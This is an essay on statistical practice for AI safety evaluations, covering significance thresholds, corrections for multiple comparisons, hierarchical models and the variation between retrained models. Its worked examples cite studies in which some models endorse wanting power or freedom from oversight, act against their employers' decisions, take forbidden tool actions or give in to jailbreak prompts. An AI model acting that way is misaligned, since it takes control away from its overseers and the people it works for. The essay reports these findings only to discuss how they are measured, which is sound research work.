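Their first argument uses the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, P = 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4. If the odds of a real effect were 1 to 10 before the study, even a factor of 3.4 raises them only to about 1 to 3. P = 0.005 corresponds to a factor of roughly 14 to 26.

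The second argument is that a stricter threshold lowers the minimum share of significant results that are false. With the same starting odds and a threshold of 0.05, that share is at least 33%, even if every study has perfect power. With a threshold of 0.005, the minimum is about 5%.

In the laboratory that tests 100 interventions, of which ten work, the new threshold would cut the share of positive results that are false from about 40% to about 12%. But with 500 prompts per model, power would fall from 65% to about 32%, so the laboratory would detect only three of the ten effective interventions. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,220 prompts per model, roughly 70% more than the 720 needed under the old threshold. Extra prompts are usually inexpensive for a safety team, but a claim about training methods may also need extra training runs, which are usually expensive.

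Benjamin and colleagues also cite the project that repeated 100 psychology studies. About 50% of the original findings with P below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, reply that part of this gap may exist because researchers adjusted their analyses until P fell just below 0.05. If so, researchers might just do the same to meet a new threshold. They also doubt that anyone knows the share of true hypotheses in a field well enough to derive a threshold from it. They propose that each team choose its own α, justify it before collecting data and, where feasible, preregister it in a dated public record.

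Mayo co-wrote that reply, which also recommends that researchers stop using the label "statistically significant," so one can evidently defend error control without defending the label. Benjamin and colleagues concede that a lower threshold doesn't solve multiple testing or selective analysis, and that these are arguably bigger problems.

### Do decisions need a threshold?

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford and a signatory of the 0.005 proposal, defends thresholds on practical grounds. Regulators must decide whether to license a drug, and doctors whether to prescribe it. In *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses*, Ioannidis (2019) argues that many scientific inferences also require a yes-or-no answer. He calls P < 0.05 a weak and easily abused filter, but thinks that removing it would make things worse. Investigators with P = 0.09 must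 now manipulate the analysis or talk up a "trend" to claim an effect, and without a threshold they could simply announce one.

In their reply *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* (2019), Amrhein, Gelman, Greenland and Blakeley McShane accept that people have to make decisions, but say they seldom have to do so in a scientific report. They want decisions to depend on the costs, benefits and probabilities of all possible outcomes. They also dispute that filtering results by significance keeps out noise, because P values are themselves very noisy. They point out that the journal *Epidemiology* banned statistical significance in 1990 and kept its reputation.

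Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, shows how far apart the two approaches can be. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, imagines a company that can adopt an innovation at a cost C of $10,000. Before any experiment, the company's beliefs about the benefit follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation σ₀ of $100,000. An experiment then gives an estimate with standard error s. The company maximizes its expected gain by adopting the innovation if

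estimate > C(1 + s²/σ₀²).

If the standard error s is $100,000, the company should adopt the innovation at any estimate above $20,000, but a significance rule that requires two standard errors would set the threshold at $200,000. When the experiment is very precise, the significance rule can instead be too lenient. If s is $1,000, an estimate of $5,000 is five standard errors above zero and highly significant, but the innovation costs twice what it brings in.

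Lakens had suggested that any such decision rule is equivalent to a P value threshold. Gelman answers that the equivalent threshold would change with the cost, the prior beliefs and the precision of the data, so nobody could use one fixed number. Lakens also objects, more practically, that researchers usually can't quantify the costs and benefits. A safety team would have to weigh a few more harmful answers against how much money a new method might cost and how much it might reduce helpfulness. But using 0.05 doesn't avoid this comparison, because the threshold implies some answer to it.

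### Choosing A when P is 0.32

Suppose the counts had been 41 harmful responses for A and 50 for B. The harm rates would be 8.2% and 10%, a difference of 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference would therefore be about one standard error above zero, and the two-sided P value would be 0.32.

The team must release one of the two models tomorrow. Suppose it starts with a flat prior, which treats every possible true difference as equally plausible. Its beliefs after the test follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.8 points and a standard deviation of 1.8. About 84% of that curve lies above zero, so the team gives A an 84% chance of being safer.

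Let L₁ be the loss from choosing A when B is safer, and L₂ the loss from choosing B when A is safer. Gelman shows that the team should choose A if

Pr(A is safer) > L₁/(L₁ + L₂).

If the two mistakes cause equal losses, the right-hand side is 50% and the team should choose A. Waiting for P < 0.05 would make sense only if the losses were very unequal. With a flat prior, a difference in A's favor reaches P = 0.05 when the probability that A is safer is 97.5%. That is the right cut-off if wrongly choosing A causes 39 times the loss of wrongly choosing B.

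The 84% is doubtful because it relies on a flat prior. Gelman (2019), in *What's wrong with Bayes*, uses the same case to criticize such priors. He argues that odds of 5 to 1 are far too generous for data that look like noise, and that anyone who kept offering such bets would soon go bankrupt. Suppose the team instead expects most training changes to shift the harm rate by about a point or less, and uses a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, as its prior. The probability that A is safer falls to 68%, but the team still chooses A because that is above 50%.

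The choice is sound, but a paper reporting that method A makes models safer would not be. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about 32% of the time, so a field that published such claims at P = 0.32 would report a difference for about a third of the pairs that don't differ. Publishing is also optional, unlike choosing which model to ship, and other laboratories may build on a published claim for years. The defense of thresholds is therefore more convincing for published claims than for the decisions that Ioannidis starts from, which are better guided by costs and benefits. A threshold fixed in advance limits what the team can claim afterward, which matters most when the team wants its own method to win.

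### When the error rate is real

The 5% limit on false positives depends on three conditions. One is that the hypothesis is fixed before the results are known, so the safety team must name in advance the two methods, the prompt set, the judge and the harm rate it will compare. If it chooses the judge after seeing which one favors A, the limit no longer applies.

The test also needs a valid error model, meaning that the standard error must reflect how much the result would vary if someone repeated the study. Mayo and Hand require only that the model's stated error rates be close to the real ones. For example, if the 500 prompts are 50 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings always get the same verdict, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% will find a "significant" difference between equally safe models more than half the time. A similar failure occurs if the claim is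 about training methods but the standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of prompts.

Finally, the team must know its family of comparisons, the set of tests across which it wants to limit false claims. A team that compares A and B on five benchmarks with two judges has made ten comparisons. If the tests were independent and the methods equally safe, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 40%. Corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, can restore the intended rate, but only if the team knows that number. Mayo and Hand acknowledge that selection is often too complicated to calculate a correct P value afterward. In that case, researchers should at least report that they selected the result.

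## Adjusting for several comparisons, and what each method costs

Now suppose the safety team does know its family of comparisons. It chose eight harm benchmarks in advance, compared A with B on each, and published all eight P values: 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.03, 0.04, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The 0.020 from the 500-prompt comparison is the third smallest. Five of the eight are below 0.05, and all five favor A.

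If the two methods were equally safe and the tests independent, at least one of the eight P values would fall below 0.05 about 34% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. Five or more would fall below it in only about one in 65,000 sets of eight tests. The team therefore has strong evidence that A and B differ somewhere, but much less clear evidence of which benchmarks they differ on. A correction for multiple comparisons is a rule for deciding which.

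### Two error rates and three procedures

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of comparisons. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, counted as zero when there are none. Limiting the familywise error rate is stricter. If a laboratory announces results in batches of 20, and each result has an independent 5% chance of being false, its false discovery rate is 5%, but about two in three batches contain at least one error.

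Bonferroni's correction limits the familywise rate. With eight tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.625% chance of producing a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive across all eight tests is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the tests aren't independent, as when benchmarks share prompts.

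Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and passes at least as many results. The team sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on. It stops at the first P value above its cut-off, and that result and all later ones fail. To see why the divisor can shrink, suppose m₀ of the eight null hypotheses are true. When the team reaches the first of these, at least m₀ tests remain, including that one, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a P value that small is at most 5%.

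Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that limits the false discovery rate. The team sorts the P values as before and gives the result at rank k a cut-off of 0.05 × k/8. It finds the last result that meets its cut-off, then passes that result and every result with a smaller P value. The reasoning is that if all eight null hypotheses were true, a cut-off of t would let through 8t false positives on average. If k results pass, the share that are false positives is therefore at most about 8t/k, and setting that share to 5% gives t = 0.05 × k/8. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of dependence.

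| Rank | P value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
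| 8 | 0.80 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Five results pass without adjustment, one passes Bonferroni and Holm, and two pass Benjamini–Hochberg. The result with p = 0.020 fails all three procedures, though it narrowly misses the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off. If the team accepted a false discovery rate of 10%, every cut-off in the last column would double and all five results would pass. The choice between 5% and 10% matters more here than the choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and 5% is a convention for this rate just as it is for a single test.

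Stricter cut-offs also reduce power. At Bonferroni's cut-off for eight tests, the power of the 500-prompt comparison drops from about 65% to about 34%. To reach 80% power, the team would need about 1,170 prompts per model on each benchmark, compared with about 720 for a single test.

### Adjust nothing, or adjust everything

The best-known argument against correcting is a 1990 paper by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. A correction lowers the risk of false positives only by raising the risk of missing real effects, and Rothman thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

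In language model research, the more common complaint is that researchers correct too little. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. It lists uncorrected multiple comparisons and violated assumptions of independence among the faults that can distort claims of significance.

Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, calls it unjustifiable either to condemn all corrections or to demand them in almost every analysis. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, develop the same view in reply to two statisticians who had advised researchers to rely on informal judgment instead of formal adjustment. Greenland and Hofman accept that advice for a study with one focused question and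 a few closely related hypotheses, as long as the researchers report every result with equal emphasis. They call it "wildly impractical" for a large exploratory search, because nobody can intuitively judge how much chance contributes to the best of hundreds of results.

They are equally critical of adjusting every comparison for every other, which they liken to insisting that a study of cause and effect account for every shared cause back to the start of the universe. Which comparisons belong together depends on what the researcher wants to know. In a study of diet and disease, it makes sense to adjust the estimates for different foods together, but not to include the effects of age and sex, which nobody expects to resemble those of food. By the same reasoning, the team could treat its eight harm benchmarks as a family and leave out a test of how fast the two models respond.

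Whether the team needs a correction also depends on what it wants to claim. If it will call A safer when any one of the eight benchmarks shows a significant difference, it has eight chances of a false positive and needs a familywise correction. If it requires a significant difference on all eight, it needs no correction, because a false claim would require a false positive on every test whose null hypothesis is true.

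### The costs behind a threshold

Greenland and Hofman think Bonferroni's correction suits only problems in which true effects are so rare, and false positives so much worse than misses, that everyone with a stake in the answer would accept a power of a few percent for each hypothesis. Power does fall that low on long lists of comparisons. With 500 prompts per model, the chance of detecting a true 4-point difference is about 12% if the team lists 100 comparisons and about 4% if it lists 1,000.

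We can check the charge by working backward from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. Let π be the share of comparisons with a real 4-point difference, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss. Moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625 prevents false positives in about 4.4% of the comparisons without a real difference, and it adds misses in about 30% of those with one. The move lowers the total cost if

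F/M > 7 × π/(1 − π).

If half of the comparisons have a real difference, the stricter threshold is better only when a false positive is more than seven times as bad as a miss. If only one in ten has a real difference, the stricter threshold is better even when a false positive is slightly less bad than a miss. So for eight comparisons, Bonferroni can be better than no correction just because real differences are rare, and Greenland and Hofman's charge is too strong.

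It is more convincing for long lists. If the team adds 92 benchmarks, the threshold falls from 0.00625 to 0.0005, and the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if F/M exceeds 38 × π/(1 − π). When half of the differences are real, a false positive would have to be more than 38 times as harmful as a miss. Yet running more tests does not make a mistaken claim about any one benchmark more harmful.

Whether safety work meets Greenland and Hofman's two conditions depends on the purpose of the test. The laboratory that screens 100 interventions, ten of which work, comes fairly close to meeting the condition about rare effects. But it has no reason to treat false positives as vastly worse than misses, since a false positive wastes some follow-up experiments, while a miss loses a method that works. It would do better to limit the false discovery rate, because it can tolerate a known share of false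 leads among the results it follows up.

Bonferroni is a particularly poor choice for a developer checking whether an update made a model more dangerous. Suppose the developer tests 20 categories of harm with 500 prompts each, and the true harm rate in one category has risen from 6% to 10%. The correction cuts the chance of detecting the increase from about 65% to about 24%, and the developer could lower it further just by adding more categories.

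Greenland and Hofman advise readers to ask who gains from each recommended adjustment. A developer gains from no correction when it wants to show that its new training method works, and from a strict correction when an outside tester is looking for harm. Greenland and Hofman conclude that disputes over adjustment come from differing goals and values, and that analysts can only show how the results change under different assumptions about costs. Greenland adds that researchers can better defend their choice if they state their funding, goals and analysis plan before the analysis.

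### Estimating all the differences together

A correction changes which results pass but leaves the estimates alone, so a 4-point difference remains 4 points. Greenland prefers hierarchical models, which change the estimates themselves. Such a model treats the true differences on the eight benchmarks as related values that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each observed difference then adds sampling error with standard error s. The model's estimate for one benchmark is

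μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (observed difference − μ).

Suppose the mean difference across benchmarks is 1 point, the spread τ is also 1 point and the standard error is 1.7 points. The fraction in brackets is then 1/(1 + 2.89) = 0.26, so about a quarter of the variance among the observed differences comes from real differences between benchmarks. The estimate therefore includes only about a quarter of each benchmark's distance from the mean. For the benchmark with an observed difference of 4 points, the estimate is 1 + 0.26 × 3, or about 1.8 points. An observed difference of −2 points rises to about +0.2.

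The 95% interval also changes, from 0.6–7.4 points using this benchmark alone to about 0.1–3.5 points under the model. The estimate still favors A because the benchmarks as a group do. But if a developer needed a gain of more than 2 points to justify switching methods, the probability of such a gain would be about 40% under the model, compared with 88% using this benchmark alone and a flat prior.

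Even statisticians who follow the likelihood principle can accept this kind of adjustment, because the other seven benchmarks measure the same two models, so their results are evidence about the eighth. Greenland and Hofman quote Donald Berry and Yosef Hochberg, who argued in 1999 that adjustments are also legitimate and often necessary from a Bayesian perspective when the quantities are related. Because the methods have both Bayesian and non-Bayesian versions, Greenland and Hofman think the dispute between the two schools has little to do with multiple comparisons.

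The team must estimate μ and τ from its own results, and eight benchmarks provide little data for this. The observed differences should have a variance of τ² + s², so a variance of 3.89 implies that τ is 1. But a variance calculated from eight numbers has a standard error of about half its own size, so these data are compatible with a τ of zero and with one of about 1.75 points. The estimate for the 4-point benchmark could therefore reasonably be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 points.

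The formula also assumes that nothing known in advance sets this benchmark apart. If it is the only one about weapons and the other seven test for insults, pulling its estimate toward theirs could hide a real effect. Greenland and Hofman recommend including such knowledge in the model. They relate the estimate for each occupation to the chemicals its workers encounter in studies of disease, and the estimate for each food to its nutrients in studies of diet. A safety team could do the same with the type of harm, the language of the prompts or the length of the conversation. Greenland and Hofman say that adding this level to the model can improve the estimates dramatically, though they grant that it does not settle how to weigh the consequences of errors.

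In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute introduced HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation data. These data are often nested, with repeated answers to each question and many questions in each benchmark. The framework is also meant for evaluations that are too expensive to repeat many times, where a separate estimate for each task would be very noisy.

### Corrections in three papers from 2026

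In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether the wording of a model's standing instructions affects how it uses tools such as a database of patient records. They compared three versions of the instructions, one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use, and measured how often each of six models took no forbidden action. Although the study compares prompts rather than training methods, it is a clear example of a planned correction. They planned 18 comparisons, three for each model, and divided 0.05 by 18 to get a threshold of 0.0028. All 18 P values were below 0.05, and 16 were below 0.0028.

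The two differences that failed Bonferroni's correction were between neutral instructions and instructions that encouraged tool use. The safe rate fell from 80% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (P = 0.007) and from 30% to 25% for Kimi K2.5 (P = 0.017). Both would have been significant under Holm's procedure, whose last two cut-offs are 0.025 and 0.05. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore lost two findings by using Bonferroni's correction, which gives no better guarantee than Holm's. All 18 P values were below 0.05, and only about one would have been if none of the differences were real, so effects were common in this study.

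A bigger problem with the P values is that the test treats all the responses as independent. Each model gave about 756 responses under each set of instructions, but these came from 84 prompts, each run nine times. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that repeated runs are correlated, which makes the P values too small. When they kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 results remained significant. A correction for multiple comparisons can't fix this error, because it starts from the same P values.

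Del Pinal and colleagues compared trained models, and they state under the tables for their two larger base models that they did not correct the tests. The tables for the models built on Qwen3.5 contain 132 pairwise tests, so Bonferroni's threshold would be about 0.0004. The main results on existential risk would remain significant under this or any other correction discussed here, although they describe single checkpoints. The model trained on principles of virtue endorsed risky statements, such as wanting power or freedom from oversight, on 49.7% of items, and the model trained to be subordinate did so on 29.1% (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶). In simulated workplaces, the two models acted against their employers' decisions in 51.2% and 29.3% of cases, respectively (P = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴³).

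The overall HarmBench results are marginal. On Qwen3.5, the subordinate model complied with 15.4% of harmful requests and the virtuous one with 9.3% (P = 0.029). Even if we correct for only the three overall comparisons in that table, this result fails Bonferroni and Holm, which both require the smallest P value to be no higher than 0.017. It passes Benjamini–Hochberg because the second-smallest P value, 0.032, is below its cut-off of 0.033.

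The same difference appeared on other base models, which supports the HarmBench finding better than any of these cut-offs does. The rates were 20.7% against 14.0% on Mistral-Large (P = 0.031), and 18.8% against 2.5% for one pair of models built on the smaller Mistral-7B (P = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸). Some of the results for single categories are weaker. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained a model on a bare instruction to be virtuous and compared it with the model trained on the full principles. Three of 13 categories of risky statements had P values below 0.05, but those differences did not all favour the same model, and the overall difference had a P value of 0.36. Only one of the three would remain significant under Holm's procedure.

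Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, corrected for far more tests. They studied how much a language model's accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic, not its safety, can improve when a coin toss decides which of its answers earn a reward. They treated each training run as one observation. They sorted 290 tests into seven families of 10 to 150 tests, applied Holm's procedure within each family, and also reported a correction across all 290.

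However, they state that they chose these analyses after inspecting the results, and that the "correction accounts for the listed tests, not all prior protocol and hypothesis choices." For example, an earlier exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs helped them select the training settings. They fixed a separate family of six tests before running its experiment. One passed, with a P value of 0.0074, or 0.044 after Holm's correction.

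Their results also show how a correction can make it almost impossible for a small experiment to reach significance. Mao and colleagues trained a Qwen model twice from each of eight seeds, once on random word fragments with a math instruction around them and once on the fragments alone. Accuracy changed more with the instruction in all eight pairs. But the smallest P value their test can give with eight pairs is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and Holm's procedure raised this to 0.10 in a family of 15 tests. Even the most extreme result from eight seeds could have reached significance only if at least nine other tests in the family had done so first.

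Every method in this section needs the full list of comparisons. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all use the number of tests, and a hierarchical model fitted only to the favorable benchmarks would overestimate the mean difference. Even a detailed paper may not give the full list. Del Pinal and colleagues disclose that they trained nine models on Qwen3.5 and report six. If the safety team had left out the three benchmarks with P values of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80, a reader who applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the remaining five would have found all of them significant, including the one with a P value of 0.020.

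## Why training runs count, not only prompts

Even a team that reports every comparison may have trained only one model with each method. Its P value of 0.020 then applies only to those two models. But a developer who adopts method A will train a new model, with a different seed and probably from a different starting point, and the new model's harm rate may not be 6%.

A company choosing which of two finished models to release can ignore this variation between training runs, but the standard error for a claim about the training methods has to include it.

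### The layers of variation

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text, and it produces a base model. Safety training is part of the later stage, post-training. Chance affects both stages, as well as the team's selection of prompts, a judge and a sample of responses.

Suppose a team applies one method to M base models, with S post-training seeds for each. Every resulting model answers the same n prompts k times, and J judges label the answers.

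| Layer | What a repeat would change | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | The base model's initial weights and the order of its training text | v₁/M |
| Post-training seed | The order of the later training examples | v₂/(M × S) |
| Prompts | Which requests the models receive | v₃/n |
| Judge | How strict the labeling is | v₄/J |
| Response sampling | Which answer a model happens to give | v₅/(M × S × n × k) |

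If the layers vary independently, the variance of the measured harm rate, which is the square of its standard error, is the sum of the last column:

v₁/M + v₂/(M × S) + v₃/n + v₄/J + v₅/(M × S × n × k).

A team that trained one model has M = S = 1. The first two terms then stay at full size no matter how many prompts the team uses, because n doesn't appear in them. The formula leaves out interactions, such as one run's unusual weakness to one kind of prompt, which would add more terms.

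It also leaves out a judge's bias toward one of the methods, which more prompts can't remove. In *DACE*, the judge that scored the main safety results had also supplied the reward during training. When two other judges re-scored the same models, the new method still did better than its main rival, but its attack success rates were no longer near zero.

### From 0.02 to 0.31

Now assume that harm rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, for method A and method B alike. Each method contributes 2.5² to the variance of the difference. Prompts and responses contribute 1.711², as before. The standard error becomes

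√(2 × 2.5² + 1.711²) = √(12.5 + 2.93) = 3.93 points.

The 4-point difference is now only 1.02 standard errors from zero, so P rises from 0.02 to 0.31. The 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to 11.7 points. The same 1,000 responses are fairly good evidence that these two checkpoints differ in safety, but almost no evidence that the training methods differ in safety.

The 2.5 points are an assumption, but a standard deviation between runs of about 0.8 points would be enough to raise P to 0.05. The team can't tell from its own data whether the real value is smaller, because a single run of each method gives no estimate of how much runs vary.

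The next table shows how more prompts and more runs would affect statistical significance if the observed difference stayed at 4 points and each run answered a new sample of prompts. The last column uses a t-test because a real team would have to estimate the variation from its own runs. With few runs, this test requires stronger evidence.

| Runs per method | Prompts per run | Standard error, in points | P if the variation is known | P if the team estimates it |
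|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.9 | 0.31 | No estimate possible |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3.6 | 0.26 | No estimate possible |
| 1 | 50,000 | 3.5 | 0.26 | No estimate possible |
| 3 | 500 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With one run per method, using a hundred times as many prompts barely changes the result, because the standard error can't fall below √12.5, or 3.54 points. With five runs per method, P returns to about its original value. The team could also keep its total of 500 prompts per method and give 100 to each of five runs. The standard error would then be 2.33 points, lower than one run per method could reach with unlimited prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference with 500 prompts per run, the team would need about nine runs per method.

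### Why clustering and pairing don't fix this

Careful evaluators already make two adjustments to the standard error, and both work at the level of prompts.

One is for answers that come in groups. If each group has m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten wordings of every request and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The standard error almost doubles, and the P value for 30 harmful responses against 50 rises from 0.020 to 0.23. Researchers can use a clustered standard error, which estimates the dependence from the data, instead of guessing ρ. The estimate depends on whether answers in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average.

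All 500 answers from one checkpoint are also a group, because one training run produced them. The correlation within this group is only 0.025²/(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.0085, if the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points and the average harm rate is 8%. But the group is so large that the variance is multiplied by 1 + 499 × 0.0085 = 5.2. This multiplies the standard error by 2.3, raising it to the same 3.9 points. The team could measure this effect with a clustered standard error only if it had many groups, and it has one per method.

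The other adjustment is for giving both models the same prompts. If r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, then

SE² of the difference = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B).

In the version of the example where both models failed on 20 of the same prompts, r is 0.48, and pairing lowers the standard error from 1.71 to 1.25 points. That is why the paired test gave P = 0.0016. But pairing reduces only the variation due to prompts, not the variation between training runs. When the variation between runs is included, the standard error is √(12.5 + 1.57) = 3.75 points and P is 0.29.

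### How much retrained models differ

The example depends on the 2.5 points, so it matters how much real models vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. They repeated each combination of model and instruction set with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then tested every model on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, using a judge model to record the share each one fulfilled.

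In the most extreme case, the same Meta model with the same data and settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point spread suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. The typical figure is lower, because this was the widest spread among many conditions and seems to include randomness from sampling the responses as well as from training. Harm rates near 80% may also vary more between runs than rates near 8%.

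The seed could also change a conclusion. The Meta models were more harmful on average when they sampled their answers with more randomness. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise. Larger effects were still clear across seeds, and fine-tuning raised the harm score in every main condition. When the team replaced the human-written answers in the training data with the model's own answers to the same questions, the harm score was far lower. This comparison of two training interventions was also based on repeated training, with five seeds.

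Fraser and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) also varied the pretraining run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 base models, which covered 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text) with three pretraining seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's refusals. A judge model labeled whether each response was a refusal.

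The data recipe explained 49% of the variance between models in how often they broke (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run explained 32% (16–59%), and the post-training seed explained 19% (11–37%). The intervals are wide, but on the central estimates, chance differences between pretraining runs and seeds together mattered about as much as the recipe. A comparison of two of these recipes using one model each would therefore have had about as much noise as signal.

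The split between the two kinds of seed matters because most safety teams repeat only post-training, if they repeat anything. In this experiment, that would have captured 19 of the 51 percentage points due to chance, or about 37%. Suppose the same split applies to the running example, and the team applied both methods to one base model that affects both harm rates equally. The pretraining part then cancels out of the comparison, leaving a standard error of about 2.75 points and a P of 0.15, but the result applies only to that base model. The team would need to test several base models to find out whether A's advantage depends on which one it uses.

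Chang and colleagues also looked at which prompts broke each model. Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 between two pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the data differed. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best against one model was still the best after a change of post-training seed in 67% of pairs, but after a change of pretraining seed in only 27%. A developer who trains a model to resist the best known attack on one checkpoint may therefore be fixing a problem specific to that checkpoint.

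Strong attacks still carried over. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. So the ranking of attacks changes more between runs than their strength does.

Training runs that share a seed can still produce different models. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed and the same initial weights. The new models resembled the original, and each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. Tiny differences in how processors carry out arithmetic can accumulate over a long run. Publishing a seed helps others repeat the procedure, but they may not get the same model.

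These models were small, and the gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters. It is unknown whether the gap is as large in frontier models, because nobody pretrains those several times to find out. All 150 models also had the same safety training, so the experiment measured how much harm rates vary, but not how much the benefit of a new training method varies from run to run.

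### A team that measured its own noise

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending weeks comparing training data and recipes for fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, with one run per version. They then retrained one version from three seeds, changing nothing else. The three runs had accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions.

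The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between single runs that the researchers had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. The usual error bar for a benchmark of that size, about ±3.4 points, accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

They also worked out how many seeds would have been enough. To detect a true difference Δ with 90% power at the 5% threshold, when runs vary with standard deviation σ, each version needs about

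2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, that is 11 runs for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

Three runs, however, give a poor estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three runs if σ is at the low end and about 400 if it is at the high end. The interval also assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is doubtful here because two runs agreed closely and one did far worse. The bad run left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. If training occasionally fails in this way, a team with one run per method might unknowingly compare a good run of one method with a bad run of the other.

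One difference between two training recipes was statistically significant. The gap was 6.9 points, smaller than the range across seeds, but the comparison used 15 separately trained models and had a P value of 0.0008. Other behaviors hardly varied across seeds. Models from all three seeds reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The study didn't measure safety, and a harm rate could vary as much as accuracy did or as little as language did, so a team has to measure the noise in the metric it reports.

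### When the margin is larger than the noise

Some safety effects are large enough to detect with only a few training runs. *DACE* trained both its own method and the closest rival, MAGIC, from three seeds each on one 7-billion-parameter model. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate averaged 19.7% for MAGIC and 6.9% for the new method, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.55 and 0.70 points. A t-test on the six runs gives P of about 0.001, and the worst run of the new method was much safer than the best run of MAGIC.

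The paper describes its core safety margins as "one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread." But the four margins it lists are 8.3, 10.3, 3.1 and 3.9 times the larger of the two standard deviations, so only one reaches an order of magnitude. The margin with the smallest ratio still gives P of about 0.03 in a t-test that allows for unequal spreads. The evidence is good for the two margins with the largest ratios and only fair for the other two, given that each side has three runs and one of MAGIC's three comes from its original publication.

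*DACE* also cites variation across seeds as a reason not to rank the two methods on how often they comply with harmless requests that look dangerous. The compliance rates differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23, so *DACE* calls the result a tie.

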